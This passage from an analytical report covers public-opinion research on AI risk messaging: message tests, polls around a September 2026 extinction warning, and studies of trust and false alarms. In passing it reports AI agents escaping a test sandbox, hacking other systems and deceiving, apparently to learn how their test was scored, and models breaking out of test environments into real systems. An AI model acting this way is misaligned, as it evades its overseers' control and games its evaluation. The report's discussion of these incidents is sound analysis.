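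Engagious credits the Hugging Face story with the improvement, but it had changed other parts of the script too. In the August version, it openly acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, which may have disarmed sceptics. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not think was true of them, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Different people may also have taken part. To isolate the story's effect, Engagious would have had to assign listeners at random to scripts that differed only in that passage.

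How a speaker tells the story could also matter. Engagious summarises it as a model escaping its "sandbox", hacking others and engaging in deception. Someone who hears only this might think the agents wanted to do damage. A fuller account would add that they seem to have been trying to find out how their test was scored. That motive is less sinister but arguably more worrying, since any ordinary task could give an AI system a similar reason to break rules.

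### Rules people support without fearing catastrophe

Participants in July supported all six proposed rules, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. The rules covered government tests of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, an emergency "kill switch", tighter export controls on AI chips, the right of states to pass safety laws if Congress does not, and more say for citizens over data centres. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. The same distrust may explain the reluctance to regulate AI that Roniger found among Republicans. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that government would enforce them well.

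If people already support a rule, a frightening message can add little support. It could still make the issue more important to them, but a dial test does not measure whether anyone later votes based on it or writes to a legislator. People also agree easily when a script presents six remedies right after a list of dangers and nobody is there to object to the cost.

The script that praised AI did badly. Participants did not believe its claims that AI would rapidly improve health, longevity, food production and the economy, solve its own energy problem, and be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. The script may have been weaker than one an AI company would use, because the client's opponents did not write it.

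The company view did not do especially well when quoted directly either. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative American think tank, asked voters about technology investor Marc Andreessen's claim that AI may well be the best and most important thing that people have ever made. According to the institute's *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence*, 32% agreed and 31% disagreed. Statements criticizing AI for serving a rich elite had higher net agreement.

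A dial test can also overrate hopeful messages. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* describes British tests in which hopeful messages that lacked accountability did well while people listened but much worse once they had thought about them. A dial test might underrate a frightening sentence, because listeners may turn the dial down when they hear something unpleasant but still remember it for days.

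### Tests for companies that promote AI

The most informative test of pro-AI messages is a randomised experiment by Teneo, a firm that advises companies on communication. In early 2026, Teneo surveyed 2,004 British adults, including a control group of 325. The others each read one of five arguments for AI, each about 150 words long. All participants then said whether they supported the increasing use of AI in Britain. The table shows the results from Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026).

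| Argument | Supported more use of AI | Found the argument believable | Found it relevant to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 45% | – | – |
| AI will make Britain a global success | 48% | 56% | 42% |
| AI can make everyone better off | 46% | 43% | 36% |
| AI will revolutionise public services | 56% | 64% | 56% |
| AI will transform everyday life | 52% | 57% | 47% |
| AI can be developed safely and responsibly | 45% | 63% | 60% |

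The last argument was a real message of reassurance, which most experiments on AI have lacked. Its point was that, although many people worry about AI's risks, clear rules, thorough testing and human accountability could manage them. People found it believable and relevant, but their support for AI was the same as in the control group.

Teneo concluded that only the argument about public services "really changed minds". That argument's effect of 11 percentage points is statistically significant even after a correction for five comparisons. But with about 336 people per argument, the margin of error for each effect is nearly 8 points, so the reassuring message could have raised or lowered support by several points. The effect of the argument about everyday life was only 4 points smaller than that of the public services argument, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

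Teneo did not report whether reassurance changed how risky people thought AI was or how much regulation they wanted. A reader might accept that safeguards can work, support new laws to create them and still not want more AI. Teneo sells advice on choosing messages, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise how badly companies choose them. About a fifth of the 502 technology professionals it surveyed picked public services as the argument most likely to persuade the public, which is no better than guessing among five arguments.

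Political groups that back the industry have released less evidence of this kind. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that technology executives and investors fund Leading the Future, a political committee that favours rapid development and lighter regulation. In the group's survey of 1,000 registered voters, 52% expected AI to have a positive impact and 36% a negative one, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026). The survey didn't test messages, so it can't show which arguments made people hopeful.

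Build American AI, a group with ties to Leading the Future, had about $50 million on hand when it began a campaign supporting data centres in August 2026. According to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026), the campaign's message was that America should lead the world in AI while protecting families and communities. This combines a claim about national success with reassurance. In Teneo's British experiment, the first had little effect and the second had no detectable effect, though American voters may respond differently.

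Political parties also test messages for their own purposes. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) drew on a sample of 6,594 people and linked AI to the cost of living. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose supporters include technology companies, objected in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that the poll offered slanted choices. One choice pitted help for workers against limits on what businesses could otherwise do. ITIF also pointed out that Blue Rose judged messages on the final slide by whether they increased support for Democrats. A message could increase that support without making anyone better informed about AI or more willing to regulate it.

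### Where the tests and the experiments seem to clash

The rankings put extinction last, but randomised experiments show that warnings about it change people's views. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. Roniger's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* found that fear raised risk perception. These results are compatible with the rankings because Hoes and Gilardi compared a warning with no warning and measured beliefs, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues compared warnings with one another and asked which would make people act. A warning can raise perceived risk without offering a remedy, and Witte's model predicts little action in that case.

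Messages about jobs ranked first in the MaxDiff test, but in Menon and Zhang's experiment, forecasts of job losses had no detectable effect on support for policies. People may find a message about jobs compelling because they already agree with it, so it has little room to change their minds. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey also found the argument about AI and music compelling, but it did little to raise their estimates of risk.

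Two British studies from early 2026 differ even more sharply on the environment. In Social Change Lab's trial, environmental harms increased people's willingness to act the most. In Teneo's survey, only 6% called electricity and other resource use the most important drawback of AI, whereas 24% chose unpredictable harms that might be large or irreversible. The questions and the descriptions of the harms differed. People can also consider runaway AI the greater danger but prefer to fight a data centre, because it has a specific location and needs planning permission.

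Engagious's listeners scoffed at promises that AI would bring longer lives and abundant food, while Teneo's readers responded well to the prospect of shorter hospital waiting lists. Earlier experiments also found that articles about everyday benefits made people more optimistic. Modest benefits may be easier to believe than dramatic ones, but none of these studies compared the two directly in the same country.

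A campaigner with 18 draft messages could combine the methods. She could use MaxDiff to choose three, randomly assign people to read one of the three or a neutral text, and count how many sign a real petition. If 20% of the people who read the neutral text sign, she would need about 1,100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a message that raises this to 25%. The four groups would total about 4,400 people, roughly four times as many as Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed.

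## Opinion polls around the extinction warnings of September 2026

Campaigners usually test a message on a few thousand people at most, but in September 2026 a warning about extinction reached a mass audience within days. Polling companies questioned Americans and Britons about AI before and after the warning. Their polls record what people think when they hear a real warning together with the replies to it. The polls have no control group, because nobody was randomly assigned to hear the warning.

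### The warnings and the replies

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reported that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also done research, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

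Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with him, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" (Fortune, 2026). He put the chance of this happening in the next ten years above 10% and admitted that Anthropic still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. In Witte's terms, this message conveys a severe threat and almost no efficacy. Forlini (2026) similarly complained that Coxon's post left the public anxious and "unsure what to do next".

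Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk had already given estimates of up to 20%, so Hubinger's figure probably made news more because of where he worked than because of the number. A 10% estimate can sound calm to colleagues in a laboratory, where it can be shorthand for great uncertainty, but it can alarm everyone else, since hardly anyone would board a plane with a 1 in 10 chance of crashing.

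Politicians responded in very different tones. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". President Trump played down the fears and argued that a slowdown would help China. The Pentagon rejected the warning, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

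Some of the industry's most reassuring statements came before September. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), published in July, Jensen Huang urged policymakers not to be driven by "science fiction" fears. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" for a Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home. By September, OpenAI's leaders sounded alarmed. The Washington Times (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", which is reassuring about the company but implies that there is a danger.

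Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days and later passed 150 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared this with earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", had about 1 million in 48 hours. Sharma sounded as alarmed as Coxon, so an alarmed tone can't by itself explain why Coxon's post got about a hundred times as many views. View counts also don't measure how many people saw a post, since one person can account for several views.

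### What the pollsters asked

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a March survey, and Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) discusses one that the magazine The Argument ran in early summer. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll for Politico that was under way within a week of Coxon's post. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and a second Quinnipiac survey, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), followed later that month. In October, Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported on a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

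Quotation marks in the table show a pollster's exact words. The other entries paraphrase the question.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 US adults | "How concerned are you about AI" | 38% very, 42% somewhat |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered US voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
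| Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | US adults | Will AI models act on their own to harm people? | Most worry that they will |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
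| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, 27% about right |

Differences between the poll questions explain much of the apparent rise in fear of extinction in this table, from 27% in June to 63% in mid-September and 73% by the end of the month. Someone who shares Hubinger's view that the chance is a little over 10% could, without changing her mind, tell The Argument that extinction is not likely, Politico that the risk is significant and Quinnipiac that she is very concerned.

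The drop in Quinnipiac's results from 80% concerned in March to 73% in September may not mean that people became less concerned. Those who said in March that they were concerned about AI may have been thinking of jobs or privacy. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, because some people take it to mean how likely they think the event is, and others how bad it would be. YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), a question put to Britons two days after Coxon's post, avoids this ambiguity by asking only whether the prospect is realistic.

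Comparing polls from different pollsters can suggest a trend in either direction. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a January Fox News poll in which 59% of voters thought AI was moving too quickly. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a May Economist/YouGov poll in which 71% said the same. AP-NORC's 64% in October looks like a 5-point rise since the warnings when compared with the Fox News figure, but a 7-point fall when compared with the Economist/YouGov figure.

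Results also depend on which answers a poll offers. Politico's respondents chose between pausing development because AI is "good enough" (48%) and continuing because of its benefits (31%). Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would apparently prefer a slowdown if it were offered.

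### What repeated questions show

Only the same question from the same pollster can show a change, and Our World in Data notes that such long-run data on AI are rare. Even then, a small change may be chance. Suppose a pollster interviews two simple random samples of 1,000 people, one before a warning and one after, and about half of each sample says yes. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022,

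and 1.96 × 0.022 ≈ 0.044. A change of less than about 4.4 percentage points is therefore within sampling error at the 95% level.

Real polls are less precise than this because pollsters have to weight the answers to correct for the kinds of people they failed to reach. Quinnipiac gives its March survey a margin of error of 3.3 points, while a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.6. With the same loss of precision, the 4.4 points in the example would become about 5.5. Not every pollster reports this loss. Politico's survey of 2,064 people has a stated margin of 2.2 points, but CBS News (2026) gave 2.7 points for a May survey of the same size.

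Quinnipiac's question about daily life is the clearest comparison across September. In April 2025, 44% of Americans thought that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. By March 2026 this had risen to 55%, and after the warnings it was 53%. If the September survey was as precise as the March one, the change has a margin of error of about 4.7 points:

−2 ± 4.7, or from about −7 to +3.

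The warnings may have had no effect on this opinion, or a small one that other news cancelled out. They probably didn't cause a large, lasting rise. The big change came earlier, and part of it came from undecided people forming an opinion, since the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% over the same eleven months.

Someone can of course become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to spoil an ordinary Tuesday. YouGov has repeated a question that is closer to the warnings. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) gives the answers of 1,989 Americans in November 2023, when 43% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the results split by political outlook:

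| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

A rise of 19 points among liberals is far too large to be sampling error, even if each poll included only 300 of them. But the rise took place over about three years, and some of it probably came before Coxon resigned. YouGov had already reported that concern about extinction among Americans in general rose after March 2025. The parties also differed half a year before the warnings. In a YouGov survey about technology in general from February and March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race.

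Other views of AI had also divided along party lines by then. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. The overall figure barely moved, so a flat average such as Quinnipiac's could also mask opposite shifts in opinion.

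YouGov reported growing worry in the United States and Britain that September, in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Together with the Quinnipiac result, this suggests that the warnings may have raised particular fears without making people expect more harm in their own lives. Estimating the size of the rise would require a poll from late August with the same questions, because a rise since an earlier poll could have started at any time in between.

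### Why a rise would not show that alarm works

Even if a poll had shown that fear of extinction rose by 8 points in September, the cause could have been something other than the tone of Coxon's post. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. New details of the break-in at Hugging Face were still emerging on the day Politico published its poll. Amodei, Altman and Musk were also calling for slower development, which offered a remedy as well as a warning.

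Americans had other reasons to turn against AI. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected it to reduce the number of US jobs over ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30 the figure rose from 62% to 75%. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) had reported in August that young people's concern was still rising. Fear about jobs can make people more receptive to bad news about AI, including extinction warnings.

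Lichtenberg thinks that opposition to data centres made the public more receptive to the warnings. In several trackers, opinion turned in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned, and by the time of Coxon's post 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll disliked the rapid building of data centres. This could explain why Coxon found a larger audience than Leike, who resigned when few people had heard of the issue. It fits less well with Sharma's small audience, unless the backlash took several months to grow. By the time Coxon posted, candidates in the midterm elections were also campaigning on data centres, which kept AI in the news for reasons unrelated to extinction.

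Lichtenberg's other explanation is the availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. In such a cascade, hearing a claim often makes it seem more plausible, so people repeat it and others hear it more often. A cascade can begin because an influential account happened to share a post early, and it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. If this is what happened, the size of Coxon's audience is weak evidence of how well he wrote.

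A national poll could also miss a real effect because many people never see a warning. If a fifth of adults read about Coxon's post, and reading about it made an extra 10% of them fear extinction, the national figure would rise by only

0.2 × 10 = 2 points.

A pollster would need two simple random samples of about 9,800 people each, one before the warnings and one after, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point rise from around 50%. All the polls in the table had much smaller samples.

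A pollster whose survey was under way on 8 September could compare people who answered just before the post with those who answered just after. This would exclude slow changes such as rising fear about jobs, but it would still measure the combined effect of the whole episode, including Coxon's claims, Hubinger's support and Trump's dismissal.

The episode left researchers some useful material for studying tone. Newport quotes a post by Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, which says that AI developers "believe their technology could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years. This is nearly the same as Coxon's claim, but it omits the reference to gambling and the phrase "kill us all". An experimenter could match the dates, remove the names and show each version to a random half of a sample.

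### Why people who expect extinction rank other issues higher

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Exactly a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not treat AI as an important issue. If that means leaving it out of the top two, then about 27 − 25 = 2% of voters did both. AI was a top issue for

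2 / 27 ≈ 7% of those who thought extinction likely, and (6 − 2) / 73 ≈ 5% of everyone else.

Rounding makes both figures uncertain by a few points. Even so, believing that AI would probably end humanity seems to have made people hardly more likely to put AI at the top of their list.

The title of Jain's article says these voters "don't care", which is too harsh. In the article, Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affect their lives. The poll offers some support for this, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Jain compares the situation to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened.

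Some of the 27% may also be thinking of a distant future. In 2023, YouGov found that 51% of Americans thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years. A person can sincerely believe that and still vote based on more immediate concerns, such as rent. People who believe Coxon's date, "by the end of the decade", can't treat extinction as a distant problem.

Others see nothing they can do. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks, and also mentioned *The Terminator*. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Witte's model predicts this kind of resignation.

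An issue also can't decide a vote unless the candidates differ on it. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage on AI. When Cruz and Sanders both sound alarmed, a voter who fears extinction has little reason to choose one party over the other on that basis. The president's attitude, however, gave the parties more to disagree about.

Finally, the 6% probably understates how much AI matters in elections, because the question about top issues separates AI from the problems people blame on it. A voter angry about an electricity bill may name the cost of living, and one who fears for her job may name the economy.

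### October and the midterm elections

About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Roughly as many said the same about protecting workers, and majorities said it about limiting environmental harm and about economic growth. Respondents could rate every goal as important, so the poll does not show that AI had become a higher priority for them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The warnings can't explain much of this support, because 74% had already said in March that the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

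The pollsters' choice of questions makes it hard to tell whether the alarm of September lasted. AP-NORC asked about the speed of AI and the government's priorities, so its results can't show whether fear of extinction had risen or faded since Quinnipiac's survey. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, from late October, found that people worried especially about privacy and trust, and that half of Britons still used AI every week. Worry was also common among frequent users in the Rutgers survey, where 48% of people who used AI daily said they were worried about it.

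The midterm elections in November suggest that AI had become a more prominent political issue. The law firm WilmerHale noted that candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Jobs and children were also the themes that Trippenbach and colleagues had found most motivating a year earlier. The news site Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though campaign groups that favoured safety rules did well and the industry's groups did poorly.

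That success is weak evidence that voters acted on a fear of extinction. Democrats won both houses by wide margins for many reasons, so a group that backed winning candidates would have looked effective even if no voter had heard its message. Pollsters could learn more by repeating The Argument's two questions to see whether people who think extinction is likely are now naming AI as a top issue more often than everyone else.

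## Trust in those who warn and those who reassure

A voter who read Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 could judge whether it was true, whether Coxon was honest and well informed, and whether to trust the legislators, regulators and companies that would have to act. A favourable judgement on one of these questions often doesn't extend to the others. A reader may think Coxon sincere but mistaken, or believe the whole warning and still oppose a new law because she expects Congress to handle it badly.

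Tone may affect perceived risk and credibility differently. Roniger's fearful article, for example, raised perceived risk even though readers found it less credible. A survey that asked only whether people "trust warnings about AI" would not show this difference.

### Why some Americans rejected the extinction statement

In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, and 59% agreed while 26% disagreed. To find out why people disagreed, the researchers showed the statement to a new sample and asked for reasons. In this sample 31.2% disagreed, and the researchers sorted their answers into themes, where one answer could fall under several.

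| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |

The 36% who named other priorities were about 11% of the whole sample (0.36 × 0.312). Many of them objected to putting AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, or brought up climate change, which the sentence leaves out. They rejected a ranking, so some might still support safety tests. Younger people gave this reason more often than older people (43.3% against 27.8%), but the researchers described that comparison as exploratory.

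Distrust of the people behind the statement is not among the recurring themes. This suggests that most objections were to the message, but people judging a sentence have less reason to mention a speaker than people watching an interview. The researchers also warned that respondents may not know their real reasons. Someone who dislikes technology executives, for example, may sincerely write that climate change is more urgent.

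### Trust and support for regulation

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to relate trust and perceived risk to support for regulation. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's trust averaged 3.42 for companies and 3.09 for governments, both below the midpoint. The table shows how strongly each belief predicted support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced AI, such as systems smarter than humans. The figures are in standard deviations and control for the other beliefs and demographic traits.

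| Belief | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is risky | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk was by far the best predictor. People who trusted governments more were less keen on slowing AI down (correlation −0.28). They also tended to trust AI companies (0.68) and AI technologies (0.62), so they presumably saw less need for a slowdown. Bullock and colleagues also concluded that people who trust the government favour regulation, but trust in government predicts more support only after accounting for trust in AI companies and technologies.

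Even then, the coefficient for slowing AI falls from 0.16 to 0.08 if the simple question replaces the researchers' index. The index also includes a question about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is closer to efficacy than to trust. A separate analysis, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), similarly found that support for legal requirements depended heavily on whether people thought the European Union's current rules were adequate.

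Neither analysis compared people who had read different messages, so neither can show that the tone of a warning changed anyone's trust. An alarming article might make readers distrust AI companies and therefore want a slowdown. But people who already distrust the companies may seek out alarming articles, and a general suspicion of powerful institutions could produce both the distrust and the fear of AI. Bullock and colleagues surveyed each person once, so they cannot tell which belief came first, and they say they could not test causes.

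### What false alarms cost

One argument against alarm is that it makes later warnings less credible. If a speaker says that AI could kill everyone by 2030 and that doesn't happen, people may ignore the next warning, even if it is a better one.

The best evidence comes from research on tornado warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from American tornadoes in places with different false-alarm rates. They estimated that a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the rate was one standard deviation higher. People there may have stopped taking shelter. However, Simmons and Sutter did not measure trust, and the places may have differed in ways they could not adjust for.

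In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads, and varied the rate of false alarms in the advice each group received. Participants made worse decisions when the rate was very high or very low. Reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference, but telling participants the probability of frost led them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

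Warnings about AI differ from both cases. Residents hear many tornado warnings and learn within the hour whether each was right. Nobody would survive to see a warning of human extinction come true, so people can only observe such warnings failing. If Evan Hubinger's estimate of a little over 10% within ten years is correct, there is an almost 90% chance that extinction won't happen in that time. If it doesn't, a listener who remembers the estimate shouldn't call the warning a false alarm, but one who remembers only "AI could kill all humans" probably will. LeClerc and Joslyn's result suggests that speakers should keep repeating the odds.

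### Warnings that sound like advertising

People may also distrust a warning because of who gains from it. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about future catastrophes, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it. As evidence of bad faith, he points out that executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 did not observe it.

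Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) describes AI executives' frightening talk about the technology as useful for raising money but bad for winning over consumers. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, called it "part fundraising", "part justifying their existence" and probably a little ego. Axios adds that the executives may simply be honest.

A warning should be unusually persuasive when it goes against the speaker's own interest. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and colleagues, a convicted criminal persuaded students better when he argued for stronger prosecutors than when he argued for weaker ones. A chief executive who says his product might kill people would have the same advantage if listeners thought he had something to lose, but not if they saw the warning as advertising. Such suspicion may be why the conservatives in Engagious's focus groups were unmoved by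 the heads of AI companies.

The advertising theory does not easily explain what many executives have said. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but he did not mention extinction in a 2024 essay on the future. If fear were mainly a way to raise money, he would have had little reason to drop the subject as OpenAI needed more money. His critics can answer that he talks about danger when it suits him, and a listener who suspects this has reason to discount both his warnings and his reassurances.

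Johnson (2026) wrote in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most U.S. voters doubt that AI company leaders will make decisions for the good of society. Having scientists deliver the message instead of executives might help less for AI than for other subjects. *AI perceived more negatively than climate science or science in general* (2025) reports on a survey in which Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general.

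### When reassurance proves wrong

People who defend alarming messages reply that false reassurance does more damage than a false alarm. Their standard example is BSE, or mad cow disease, which vets identified in British cattle in 1986. A government working party reported in 1989 that the disease was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers and officials repeated the reassuring part for years. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras.

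On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a new fatal brain disease in ten people. The disease has since killed 178 people in Britain. A public inquiry under Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers had believed the risk was remote and had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. But the inquiry found that "this campaign of reassurance was a mistake", and that the public had felt betrayed and had lost confidence in what the government said about risk.

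The BSE crisis shows how badly reassurance can fail, but not how often, because nobody holds an inquiry when officials play down a danger and turn out to be right. The main fault was not the ministers' calm tone. They could have said just as calmly that the risk was probably small, that scientists were unsure, and that this was why they had banned the most suspect parts of the cow from food.

In *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), a survey about tornadoes, Ripberger and colleagues found that people trusted the American weather service less if they thought it often gave false alarms or often missed tornadoes.

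In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested reassurance directly by showing more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a vaccine. Openness about its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust. Officials who will need the public to listen to them again therefore have a reason to mention drawbacks, even if hiding them might seem more persuasive at the time.

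### Admitting uncertainty

Speakers often leave out their doubts because they fear looking incompetent. For *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues showed 5,780 people facts such as unemployment figures, with or without a statement of uncertainty. One of the five experiments ran on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. Trust fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, such as a remark that the true figure could be higher or lower, and hardly fell when the uncertainty was given as a numerical range.

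Admitting uncertainty can also protect trust in a speaker who later turns out to be wrong. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) had 328 British adults read either a certain or an uncertain version of a government announcement about how well a vaccine worked, followed by conflicting information. Trust fell more among those who had read the certain version, by 0.34 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56). Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a failed AI forecast, though participants saw the conflicting information within minutes rather than years.

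A company may fear that candour will frighten off its customers. Xu and Dong (2026), in *The responsibility to inform*, wrote two blog posts for an invented company called BrightPathAI. One discussed the product's known limitations and described its training data, user forums and independent ethics board, while the other was vague and promotional. Among 270 Americans, the frank post increased readiness to use the product by 0.97 points on a seven-point scale by making the company seem more open, and reduced it by 0.31 points in other ways. The net gain was therefore

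0.97 − 0.31 = 0.66 points.

The frank post mentioned an ethics board and forums as well as the company's limitations, so the board and forums may have helped the company more than its honesty about those limitations did. Xu and Dong also measured readiness to use a product, which is different from trusting the company when it says that AI is dangerous or safe.

People can lose trust in a product without losing trust in the person who warns them about it. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who read about the risks of using chatbots for health information trusted the chatbots 0.45 standard deviations less than people who did not. Anyone who thinks people rely on chatbots too much would consider this a success. But readers became no more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, so the warnings seem to have made them generally warier rather than better at judging.

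Much of the uncertainty about AI is open disagreement among experts. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020), Gustafson and Rice found that error ranges and probabilities usually did not harm a message, but disagreement among scientists usually did. A speaker who honestly reports that some leading AI researchers fear extinction and others think the idea absurd may therefore lose some trust. Hiding the disagreement would also be risky, since most listeners will soon hear from the other side.

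### How likely a danger must be to deserve attention

The philosopher Huw Price thinks that critics of extinction warnings ask for too much certainty. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. He was answering the 2023 *Nature* editorial that called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and not constructive.

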